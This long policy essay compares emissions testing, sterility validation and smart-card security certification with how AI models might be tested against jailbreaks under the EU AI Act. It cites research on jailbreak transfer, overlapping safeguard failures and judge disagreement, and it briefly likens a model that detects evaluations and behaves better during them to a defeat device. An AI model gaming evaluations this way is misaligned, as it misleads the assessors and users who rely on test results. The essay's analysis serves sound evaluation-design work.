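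With a fixed cycle, two laboratories that test the same car should get similar results, and a maker can't blame a failure on traffic. But an engine's computer has tens of thousands of adjustable settings, and engineers who know the cycle to the second can choose the ones that suit it. In 1997 a European Parliament committee warned that "manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle". It also pointed out that most trips in towns were shorter than 3 kilometres, too short for the engine to get as warm as it did in the test.

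The Commission started looking into road tests in 2007, according to *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. New models didn't have to pass one until September 2017.

### How far road emissions exceeded the limit

Since 2015, the Joint Research Centre has tested 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road using the same method. About 30 were types that authorities had approved before the road test became compulsory. Most of the older diesels emitted up to several grams per kilometre, compared with limits of 0.18 and 0.08 grams. The emissions figures are each car's highest result, not its average, and the sample of older cars is small, but measurement error can't explain a gap of that size.

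Several governments ran their own tests after the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. In the German programme, Cockerill reports, cars from every manufacturer exceeded the limits on variants of the laboratory cycle, such as one that began with a hot engine. This is the closest parallel to the poetry study, because the good results disappeared after only a small change to the form of a familiar task. British officials found that many cars far exceeded the limits on the road. Lawyers for car owners put the excess at up to 12 times the limit in some cases, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers accused in huge UK lawsuits of cheating diesel emissions tests* (2025), but they have an interest in a high figure.

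### Cheating and tuning

Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests of its diesel cars. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road, and their results led to an official investigation and, in September 2015, to a formal accusation by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The software compared how the car was being driven with the predictable course of the test. A car might start in a clean mode, but once it accelerated in a way that didn't fit the cycle, typically within seconds, it switched to a mode that fed less exhaust gas back into the engine. With less exhaust fed back, combustion is hotter and produces more nitrogen oxides, enough that the car would have failed the test in this mode.

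Volkswagen admitted installing such software in 11 million vehicles and has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

EU law had banned "defeat devices" since the late 1990s. A defeat device is any part of a car's design that senses something such as speed or temperature to adjust the emissions controls, and makes them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. A maker can justify a device that protects the engine from damage and keeps the car safe, or one that works only while the engine starts.

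Many other cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, even without test-detecting software like Volkswagen's. Their makers had often set the emissions controls to work well in a range of temperatures that included the laboratory's, and to do less in the cold. The makers said this prevented soot from building up in the engine. A car with such a "thermal window" doesn't need to detect the test, because the laboratory is always warm enough.

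Whether this is lawful depends on how a court reads the ban. Cockerill ruled in July 2026 that a device is unlawful only if its purpose is to make the emissions controls work differently when it senses a test. In a follow-up ruling, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Constable (2026) confirms that this reading doesn't cover devices that merely optimise a car for the laboratory cycle. Three of the 20 sample vehicles had an unlawful device. By the claimants' count, the number would have been 12 on a broader reading.

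Courts in the EU may well take the broader view. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* notes that Cockerill declined to follow several judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The claimants intend to appeal, according to *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026), a statement from Leigh Day, one of their law firms.

The three vehicles show that a test based on purpose can give odd results. In some Peugeot and Citroën cars, the unlawful device changed how the engine injected fuel. It was active in the fastest part of the laboratory cycle but ran for only one second in a road test. A Mercedes device that controlled the coolant had a timer slightly longer than the laboratory test. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge still found that this device did not make the emissions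 controls less effective.

A device can therefore be unlawful even if it causes no extra pollution. A car that pollutes heavily on the road can also be lawful, because the emissions limits applied only in the laboratory, as both sides in the case agreed. A Euro 6 diesel could emit 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory and 800 on the road without breaching the limit.

People who live beside a busy road breathe the same air whether a carmaker cheated on the emissions test or tuned its cars to it. AI developers can also produce misleading scores in either way. Training a model on prompts in a benchmark's style is a form of tuning, perhaps done in good faith, while a model that recognises an evaluation and behaves better during it is closer to a defeat device.

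The AI Act does not expressly ban defeat devices. Such a ban would be worthwhile, but hard to enforce if it depended on purpose. The London trial lasted 13 weeks, the experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages, and the court found none of the methods for isolating the effect of a single setting entirely satisfactory. Proving what makers intended matters less if they have little to gain from tuning to the test.

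### A test without a fixed route

In the road test, called Real Driving Emissions, somebody drives the car in ordinary traffic with a portable measuring instrument attached to the exhaust. The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and consists of roughly equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving, each at least 16 kilometres long. In the urban part, the car must average between 15 and 40 km/h and be stationary for 6% to 30% of the time. On the motorway, it must spend at least five minutes above 100 km/h. The start and finish can't differ in altitude by more than 100 metres. The original rules allowed temperatures from −7°C to 35°C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres.

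The exact trip within those ranges isn't fixed. A carmaker can't predict when a lorry will pull out or how long the lights will stay red, so it can't tune the engine to one sequence of speeds. The surest way to pass is to build emissions controls that work across all of those ranges.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) also says that the test should potentially cover all driving situations, but that nobody should use extreme driving to make a car pass or fail. This is fair to car makers, since an engine that pollutes more when the driver accelerates hard every ten seconds may still be clean in normal use.

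The road test supplements laboratory testing, and new models have to meet the limits in both. A longer and more varied laboratory cycle replaced the old one when the road test was introduced. The laboratory test gives results that others can repeat, and the road test shows whether the emissions controls also work outside the laboratory. An AI assessment could combine a benchmark with varied attacks for the same reasons.

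### How much to allow for error

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the road test has a looser pass mark. The Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor", which it has lowered twice. The Joint Research Centre gives these values for nitrogen oxides, from which the highest permitted result for a diesel car follows:

| Standard | Conformity factor | Highest permitted result on the road |
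|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Euro 6d, from 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, from 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The Joint Research Centre describes the first factor as an allowance for statistical uncertainty, but the regulation says it was also meant to let makers adapt gradually. The Commission later put the measurement margin at 43%, so well over half of the original 110% allowance must have been to give makers time. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* says the concession followed lobbying by the industry.

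Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors, and in December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour. The court held that the Commission had no power to amend limits set by Parliament and the member states, and gave the Commission 12 months to change the rules, according to ClientEarth's *Cities as the new environmental watchdog in the EU*. The Commission responded by proposing to write the same two factors, 2.1 and 1.43, into the main law. A paper from the Council of the European Union shows that Parliament wanted to abolish conformity factors by 30 September 2022, so that road results would count without any allowance.

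The cities lost on appeal in January 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation did not directly concern the cities because it didn't stop them from restricting traffic. This left no ruling in force on whether the Commission was entitled to loosen the limit. People who object to a lax AI standard might have their case rejected for the same reason, however good their evidence.

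An AI test also needs an allowance for error, because automated judges mislabel some answers. The diesel case suggests keeping that allowance separate from any leniency that gives the industry time to adapt. If a standard's pass mark combines the two, buyers can't tell how much of it is for measurement error, and it's harder to argue for a smaller allowance when measurements improve.

### Checks on cars already in use

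Under the old rules, officials could check whether a car still met the limits after some years on the road, but they used the same laboratory cycle. The cheating software in a Volkswagen would have detected the cycle, and the car would have passed again. More frequent checks of that kind would have found worn parts but would not have exposed the fraud.

A 2018 regulation requires the member states and the Commission to test cars already in use, in the laboratory and on the road, and to look for defeat devices. The Joint Research Centre has been responsible for the Commission's share of this work since September 2020. Other rules from 2018 let accredited independent laboratories carry out in-service checks. This makes sense because university researchers uncovered the diesel scandal with their own measurements. The equivalent for AI would be to let qualified outsiders test the version that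 customers use and to require an authority to act on what they find.

Since 2016, makers have also had to describe to the approval authority every strategy that changes how the emissions controls work and the conditions in which it operates. Under Commission guidance from 2017, authorities should demand strong evidence, including "proof of catastrophic engine damage", when a maker says a strategy protects the engine. An AI maker could similarly be required to list the filters and hidden instructions around its model and say when each one is active.

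Euro 7, the newest standard, has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later. The corresponding dates for buses and lorries are May 2028 and May 2029, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reports that the standard concentrates on brakes, tyres and batteries rather than stricter exhaust rules.

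### Cleaner cars, within limits

The road test worked. The Joint Research Centre drove roughly 90 cars that had needed a road test for approval, and in the permitted conditions all of them met the road limits for nitrogen oxides, including the conformity factors. Some of the improvement may come from technology that makers would have introduced anyway, but the Centre credits the new rules with forcing them to improve their exhaust treatment and keep it working properly.

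The result doesn't extend to conditions outside the permitted ranges, where the road limits don't apply and the brief gives no measurements. A diesel in northern Finland in January may pollute much more than it did in its test. The test also represents short trips poorly. The rules have covered cold starts since their third revision, in December 2016, according to *Real Driving Emissions*, a page from AECC, a trade association for emissions-control companies. But even the urban part of the test is at least 16 kilometres long, so the first few minutes count for much less than they do on a drive to a nearby school.

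These gaps are tolerable for cars because the permitted conditions include most driving, and the conditions drivers meet don't depend on which ones a maker has neglected. Suppose a car's emissions controls fail on one trip in 50. Ten randomly chosen test trips would miss the fault 82% of the time, but drivers would also meet it on only 2% of their trips. If an AI system has a weakness that affects one in 50 kinds of prompt, ten random tests are just as likely to miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

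Varying the test is still worth copying. If an assessor draws the wording, language and length of the attacks from wide ranges, a developer gains little by training on one known set. Varied tests also give a much better estimate of how the system performs with ordinary users. But publishing the ranges, as the road-test rules do, would show attackers where to look first.

A test of resistance to attack would also have to drop the rule against extreme driving. It is unfair to test a car by pushing it until something breaks, but attackers treat AI systems that way. The test would need updating more often, because attacks on language models change much faster than roads and weather.

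## Sterile medical devices: testing against the hardest known case

A company may label a syringe "sterile" only if the chance that it carries a living microbe is at most one in a million. The Medical Device Regulation sets rules for sterile devices but doesn't define "sterile", as BSI's *Designating of medical devices as sterile and the MDR* points out. The one-in-a-million limit comes from *EN 556-1:2024*, a standard for devices that the maker sterilises in their final packaging. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* cites this standard, so a maker that meets it gains the presumption of conformity. Regulators can accept a higher probability for devices that such sterilisation would ruin, for example because they contain living cells.

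A manufacturer can't confirm by testing syringes that at most one in a million carries a live microbe, because a laboratory would have to open about three million of them without finding any, and the company couldn't sell those syringes afterwards. EN 556-1 instead requires records showing that each device went through a validated process, which is one the manufacturer has already shown to kill microbes reliably enough. To show this, the manufacturer tests the process on organisms that are harder to kill than any likely to be on the syringe, and uses the results to calculate the chance that a microbe survives the full process.

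### The half-cycle method

Makers use ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that passes through packaging, to sterilise devices that heat would damage. The standard for it, EN ISO 11135, is also on the Commission's list. ISO has drafted a new edition (ISO, 2025), but the 2014 edition included two ways to validate the process (ISO, 2014). One starts from the microbes found on the product. The other, the "overkill approach", is still more common, according to *Traditional EO Monitoring*, a page from the sterilisation company STERIS AST.

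The overkill approach uses biological indicators, small carriers that each hold at least a million highly resistant bacterial spores. The laboratory first runs a very short cycle that some spores should survive. STERIS AST's *Ethylene Oxide Validation* explains that this cycle shows whether the laboratory can detect survivors and how the indicator compares with the product's own microbes. The laboratory then runs three cycles at half the planned exposure time, and each must kill every spore. The maker doubles that exposure time for routine production. Some companies add a winter study to simulate devices arriving in a cold trailer.

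The calculation depends on the D-value, which the *EO sterilization glossary* (2016) defines as the time in minutes needed to inactivate 90% of a test organism under stated conditions. If microbes die at a constant proportional rate, each further D-value kills 90% of those still alive. Starting with N₀ spores, the number expected to be alive after t minutes is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose D is 10 minutes. A million spores fall to 100,000 after 10 minutes, 10,000 after 20 and one after an hour. A second hour divides the number by a million again, for twelve tenfold reductions over the full cycle. The expected number of surviving spores is then 0.000001, which means there is a one-in-a-million chance that one spore is still alive.

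No one observes the second million-fold reduction directly, because that would require an indicator with a trillion spores. *The overkill methods*, a page from the indicator supplier Mesa Labs, describes such an indicator as impossible to produce.

The method has some margin. After exactly six tenfold reductions, each indicator would still hold one living spore on average, and about 63% of indicators would show growth. If dozens of indicators show none, the half cycle must have achieved more than six reductions. A real syringe also carries far fewer microbes than an indicator. If it carried 100 microbes as tough as the spores, the chance that any would survive the full cycle would be one in ten billion.

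The method assumes a known order of difficulty, in which the indicator is harder to kill than whatever is on the product. It also assumes a regular relation between dose and effect, so that the second half of the cycle works as well as the first. EN 556-1 says only that the killing of a pure culture "often approximates" an exponential curve. Microbes sheltered by a speck of dirt, for instance, may die more slowly than the rest, which is one reason makers must also keep contamination low before sterilisation.

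### One virus standing in for a whole class

Disinfectant makers use an order of difficulty to make much broader claims. Under *EN 14476:2025* (2025), a laboratory mixes the product with a virus and some protein, to imitate dirt, and stops the reaction after a set time, between 30 seconds and two minutes for a hand rub. The product must cut the amount of infectious virus by four tenfold steps, or 99.99%. Soap-like hand washes need only two steps. A product that passes with a few chosen viruses may claim to work against many others:

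| Claim | Test viruses for a hand rub | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Active against enveloped viruses | Vaccinia virus | All viruses with a fatty outer layer, such as influenza, HIV and coronaviruses |
| Limited spectrum | Adenovirus, murine norovirus | The same, plus noroviruses, rotaviruses and adenoviruses |
| Virucidal | Poliovirus, adenovirus, murine norovirus | Viruses with and without the fatty layer |

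In 2020, few laboratories could work with the new coronavirus, but hospitals could already choose disinfectants that had passed tests with vaccinia. *The European tiered approach for virucidal efficacy testing* (Eggers, Schwebke et al., 2021) reports that vaccinia had been the most resistant virus in earlier comparisons with Ebola and two other coronaviruses, and that later tests confirmed the effect of several products on the new one. There was also a physical reason to expect this, since many disinfectants work by breaking up the fatty layer that all these viruses share.

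The test virus isn't always the hardest to inactivate. Thirty years ago, European tests used hepatitis A, the most resistant virus, but poliovirus replaced it because hepatitis A was difficult to handle in a routine laboratory. *Suitable Disinfectants with Proven Efficacy for Genetically Modified Viruses and Viral Vectors* notes that European standards for surface disinfection don't yet account for hepatitis A, hepatitis E or the highly resistant parvoviruses. The tests therefore don't fully support the label "virucidal".

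The order of resistance can also change with the conditions. Adenovirus seems to survive in alcohol at 20°C, probably because its particles clump together and later separate. The alcohol works when it is a few degrees warmer, so the standard now sets 25°C for this virus, which is still within the range of skin temperature. For instruments and textiles disinfected at 40°C or more, the test virus is a parvovirus.

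These claims come under different law from the syringe. In *Use of the European standardization framework established by CEN/TC 216*, Bolten, Schmidt and Steinhauer explain that hand disinfectants are biocides under the Biocidal Products Regulation, while disinfectants for medical instruments are medical devices. A surface disinfectant can be both if a hospital uses it on an incubator and on the floor. Bolten and colleagues, who worked in the industry, describe the umbrella standard that refers to EN 14476 as a harmonised standard for medical devices. But neither standard was on the Commission's list in April 2025, and the new edition of EN 14476 drops its references to medical device law. Passing the test is useful evidence under both laws, but it doesn't by itself bring a presumption of conformity.

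### Prions

Prions are misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain diseases, such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people and scrapie in sheep. *Resistance of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Prions to Inactivation* traces the discovery that prions are hard to inactivate back to a sheep vaccine. Its makers prepared it from sheep brains and other organs, treated it with formalin and certified it free of viruses, but many of the vaccinated sheep developed scrapie. The certificate may well have been correct, because a prion isn't a virus. The definition of "sterile" in EN 556-1 covers only microorganisms, and a prion isn't one of those either, so an instrument could meet the definition and still infect a patient.

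*Recent Advances in Prion Inactivation by Plasma Sterilizer* reports that steam at 121°C for 20 minutes, ultraviolet light and gamma rays all fail to make prions harmless. Spores were a sound choice for the hardest case among microbes, and nobody had reason to test against anything else until animals fell ill.

Even among prions there may be no single hardest case. Mohri, Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *A two-step processing method is recommended*, coated steel wires with two human prion strains, M1 and V2, treated the wires and implanted them in mouse brains. After 20 minutes of steam at 134°C, slightly longer than the World Health Organization recommends, M1 infected all six mice and V2 none of ten. M1 also infected a larger share of mice after treatment with a weaker sodium hydroxide solution (six of six, against four of ten for V2), but V2 did after a stronger one (seven of 11, against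 two of six for M1).

With so few mice, the reversal could be chance, and the differences between treatments weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The steam result is harder to dismiss. Boiling in a detergent and then steaming at 121°C worked on both strains. None of 16 mice became infected after this combination, although neither step was enough alone.

### Whether attacks on AI have an order of difficulty

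A hardest-case test for a language model would need an attack known to be harder to resist than others, just as the spores are harder to kill than other microbes. The best evidence on whether such an attack exists comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave each of 75 small models the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models, and sent all of them about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Some of the models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

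The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs of such models. Testers who picked the single hardest attack using one model would therefore usually have picked the wrong one for its near-twin. But the rough order of prompts by difficulty was similar. Attack success rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.81 between the two models, and the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often broke the other about 93% as often. A set of hard attacks therefore carries over much better than the single hardest one. These models had a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to products.

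Harmful requests can also be ranked only roughly. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed how 81 models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Three separate refusal scales predicted the answers clearly better than a single scale did. One was for direct requests, one for requests set in a longer text, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted material. A quarter of HarmBench is about copyright, and refusing to print song lyrics is unsurprisingly a different skill from refusing to explain how to make a bomb. Still, a model's place on one scale doesn't determine its place on another.

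As with adenovirus, results depend on the conditions. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports tests of seven models against three attacks, with each attack kept the same while the model's operating state changed. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one change made the attack succeed more often. The researchers tried more than one state, so a few small increases would be unremarkable, but many of the increases were large.

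### Whether resistance carries over

Even a reliable ranking of attacks by difficulty would help only if a model that resists the hard attacks also resists the easier ones. The same gas kills both spores and ordinary bacteria, but a model might resist one attack for reasons that don't apply to another.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training an image recognition model against one kind of distortion sometimes made it weaker against others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting. When they trained a model on three kinds of attack at once, it recognised only 50% of handwritten digits under attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that training on one kind of pattern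 helped against many other distortions, while training on JPEG compression did harm.

Some results for language models are more hopeful. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence trained on one family of attacks at a time. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, 98.3% when trained only on jailbreaks written by people, and 97.2% when trained only on computer-optimised strings of text. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that every family needs its own defence, and they contrast with the poor transfer between some families in the Laya experiments.

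It isn't quite evidence for a hardest case, however, because training on the plain requests, presumably the easiest family, worked almost as well as training on the others. The defence therefore seems to respond to something that all the attacks share. An average can also hide one family that gets through. In a test for excessive caution, the defence wrongly refused 10% to 11% of requests, a rate that a company might not accept.

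Maple and colleagues warn that a model may also resist a hard attack only because its developer trained it to refuse anything in that form, including harmless requests.

### Why the arithmetic doesn't carry over

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a longer exposure is another layer of safeguards. Suppose one filter misses one attack in 1,000, and the maker adds a second that is just as good. If their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a million would get past both. Following the same logic as the half cycle, the maker could support that claim by testing each filter on a few thousand attacks.

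But filters tend to miss the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found an average overlap of 0.585 across 15 pairs of safeguards, on a scale where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always fail together. With that much overlap, the two filters in the example would let through about one attack in 1,700. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful behaviours are easier to elicit than others regardless of the safeguard, which is further evidence that requests have a rough order of difficulty. The second filter therefore helps least where the first is weakest. Layers that work in different ways may do better, as they did with prions, but a maker would have to test the combination.

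It's also harder to tell whether an attack has failed than whether a spore has died. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two automated judges graded the same 12 million answers, and the success rate was 4.4% according to one and 0.3% according to the other.

### A hardest-case claim for a model

If a known hard attack succeeds against a model, the assessor has shown that the model is vulnerable and can refuse the certificate without first testing milder attacks.

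A pass could support a claim about a limited class of attacks, like the claim "active against enveloped viruses". It might be that a model resists single messages that reword a harmful request in another style. Independent laboratories would first have to compare many rewording attacks on many models and find a set that is nearly always at least as hard to resist as the rest. They would have to repeat the comparison as new attacks and models appeared. Because the worst attack differs even between very similar models, the assessor should also search for attacks suited to the model being assessed. The claim would be premature today because no laboratory appears to have done such a comparison for any class of jailbreak.

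Even then, a pass would provide no evidence about attacks outside the class, such as long conversations, and it couldn't justify claiming a failure rate far below what the testers had measured. A maker that saw no successes in 3,000 attempts has evidence for a rate of around one in 1,000 on those attacks, but it has no D-value to extrapolate from that to one in a million.

The hard attacks would also stop being useful as a test once developers had trained on them. A syringe maker gains nothing by learning which spores the laboratory uses, because a process that kills them will also kill weaker microbes. But the test attacks would be among the easiest for a model trained on them to resist, so a pass would no longer imply anything about its resistance to other attacks in the class.

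## Smart cards and other certified IT products: rating the attacker's effort

A bank card has to protect its secret keys from a thief who may have laboratory equipment. No chip can withstand an attacker with unlimited time and money, so certifiers estimate how much effort the easiest successful attack would take, counting time, skill and equipment. They then certify the chip as resistant to attackers who can't put in that much effort.

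The method is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counts 5,394 certified products, about a third of them smart cards, and reports that most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros. The EU's version, called EUCC, has applied since February 2025 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). An EUCC certificate is separate from the CE marking, and makers can't issue their own.

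### From the maker's claim to the laboratory's attack

The maker first writes a "security target", which describes the product, what it protects and which threats it resists. For common products such as passports, the maker can adopt a template called a protection profile, so that competing products make the same claims. The maker also chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, with higher levels requiring the product to resist stronger attackers. The chosen level is close to a robustness claim, but it sets a limit on the attacker's effort rather than on the failure rate.

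A laboratory then studies the design, including the source code if necessary, looks for weaknesses and attacks the product. For smart cards, it must follow *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The document suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the top level. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing the certificate. For the three upper levels, the laboratory and the certification body both need authorisation from a national authority, which interviews them and reviews at least one pilot project. This is a more practical check of competence than anything the AI Act requires of its notified bodies.

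The laboratory doesn't have to finish every attack. If it extracts part of a key, it can estimate the effort needed for the rest. It may also get special samples with some protections switched off, which help it find weak spots faster. It then scores the attack twice, once as an outsider without those samples would have to do it, and once with points added for how hard the samples are to obtain. It normally uses the lower total. An AI assessor could do the same after testing a model with its filters off.

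### A worked example

The smart card method scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) points out that the general Common Criteria method combines the two. ENISA separates them because an attack that took an expert weeks to develop may become much easier to repeat once somebody publishes a script.

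Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding a way to extract a key from a payment chip. She uses documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement, six sample cards and equipment that costs €60,000. Someone less skilled can then follow her instructions and break another card in five hours with the same equipment. ENISA's tables give these points:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
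|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

The sum is 22. If the laboratory finds no cheaper attack, that total determines the highest level the chip can meet:

| Points for the cheapest attack | Attacker the product resists | Highest level met |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
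| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The chip meets AVA_VAN.3, so a maker that had claimed level 4 or 5 would have to improve it. Suppose a redesign leaves the weakness in place, but both attackers now need equipment costing over €200,000 and an expert to run it, and each repetition takes two weeks. Finding the attack then scores 15 and repeating it scores 16. The total of 31 is just enough for the top level.

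These totals are less exact than they look, because specialists set the points by convention and a single point can separate two levels. The maker can challenge the laboratory's scores, and the certification body decides if the two can't agree. Scoring still requires the assessor to state what kind of attacker it assumed, which benchmark scoring doesn't.

### Keeping up with new attacks

ENISA's document includes a catalogue of attack methods compiled by chip makers, laboratories and certification bodies. Laboratories must consider every method, though they needn't carry them all out, and the document encourages them to look for new ones. The public version only outlines each attack, and certification bodies hold the details. But because chip makers help write the catalogue, none of its methods are kept secret from them. This matters less for chips than for AI, because a chip maker that knows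 about an attack still has to build a defence against it, whereas an AI developer could train on the listed examples and remain vulnerable to slightly different ones.

Scores also fall over time. The effort of inventing a new attack stops counting toward the score on a date the certification bodies agree on, because later attackers won't have to invent it again. An unchanged chip design that earned 31 points at its first evaluation might earn 26 at the next.

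The catalogue and tables need updating too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the February 2025 version binding only at the end of December, and evaluations already under way could keep using the old one. Ten months is fast compared with the six years a European standard takes on average, but it would be slow for a catalogue of jailbreaks.

A certificate normally lasts at most five years. If the threats change but the product doesn't, the same laboratory can repeat the vulnerability analysis. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for an unchanged system that has become easier to attack.

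However, EUCC sets no regular date for this reassessment. The maker can ask for one, or the certification body can start a review for "justified reasons". Janovsky and colleagues report that German and Dutch bodies require a fresh evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a chain of products that build on each other. National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates a year. They are supposed to choose according to risk, but if they chose 4% at random each year, a certificate would have less than a one in five chance of being checked during its five years.

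A maker that learns of a possible weakness must analyse it, using the attack scores where they apply. If only an attacker stronger than the claimed level could exploit the weakness, it is called "residual" and the certificate can stand. If an attacker at or below that level could exploit it, the maker must propose a fix, and if no fix exists, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. The body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with extensions, and the maker must then tell its customers why.

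Makers can include a procedure for patches in the original certification. If a patch fixes a critical weakness, the maker can send it to customers while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product, as long as the maker submits the patch within five working days. This avoids a problem with the AI Act, which gives makers a reason to delay fixes. The procedure would suit adding a filter in front of a language model better than retraining the model, because the laboratory has to verify that a patch to one part won't weaken the security of the rest, and retraining can change the model's answers to any prompt.

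### Two flaws that certification missed

On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers warned Estonia about a flaw, later called ROCA, in the chips of its national identity cards. Someone with enough computing power could in theory have impersonated a cardholder and signed documents in their name. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The authorities suspended the digital certificates of 760,000 cards from 3 November, and a month later people had updated about 330,000 of them.

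The flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including some in identity documents from Austria, Slovakia, Spain and Taiwan. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a later review by the Estonian Information System Authority, says that neither the international warning system nor the vendors alerted Estonia in time. A memo had gone to all EU members that June, but as *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) explains, it named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, so even a search for products built on the chips in the memo would have missed it.

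*Chain of trust* found that 77 other certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on one chip with the ROCA flaw. AI products have a similar dependence when dozens of companies build on one model. EUCC now requires a maker that finds a possible weakness to tell the holders of certificates that depend on its product. The AI Act requires companies to agree on what information they exchange, and a standard could require them to include this warning.

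EUCLEAK, a vulnerability made public in September 2024, is harder to explain under the scheme. It affected security chips from Infineon, the same manufacturer. According to NinjaLab, the security company that found it, it went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations. An attacker who had a YubiKey 5 (a small device for logging in to websites) for a few minutes could make a working copy of it. Versions with firmware 5.7 or later are not affected.

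The attack needs expensive equipment and technical skill, and NinjaLab still considers an affected key safer for logging in than using no key. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said the country's identity cards were not vulnerable. The office issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports, and was still examining other products.

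The 80 evaluations probably gave far fewer than 80 independent chances to find the flaw. When a laboratory evaluates a product built on a certified chip, it relies on the chip's earlier evaluation, and under ENISA's rules it shouldn't repeat that work. Laboratories also follow the same catalogue of attacks. Reusing an evaluation saves money, but a mistake in the first one can pass into all the later ones. Similarly, if 80 companies certified products built on one language model and all reused the same test of that model, a buyer would have only one test result for the model.

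The failure rate of certification is hard to estimate. *sec-certs* matched about 5,400 certified products with a public vulnerability database and found that 362 of them had at least one entry. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, and the rest were already public when the product got its certificate. The matching was automatic and about 89% accurate, so these figures are approximate. The smart card industry rarely reports to the database, so the figures are weak evidence about smart cards.

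Among other products, those with a higher AVA_VAN level tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.34), but only very slightly fewer of them (−0.08). This modestly supports the idea that deeper analysis catches the worst flaws, though makers that pay for a higher level may also be more careful in other ways.

### How a security certificate can count under the AI Act

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can create a presumption that a high-risk system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The scheme's reference must be published in the Official Journal, and the presumption extends only as far as the certificate covers those requirements. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret both robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15 as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. A certificate showing that a CV-ranking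 system protects its encryption keys would therefore be weak evidence that the system resists hidden instructions in a CV.

The Cyber Resilience Act provides a second route to meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's essential requirements counts as compliant if the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. One essential requirement is that products go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a published jailbreak counted as one, the maker would have to fix it before sale, a clearer obligation than any in Article 15. But the Act was written with conventional software in mind, and a maker could argue that a chatbot's refusals aren't a security function.

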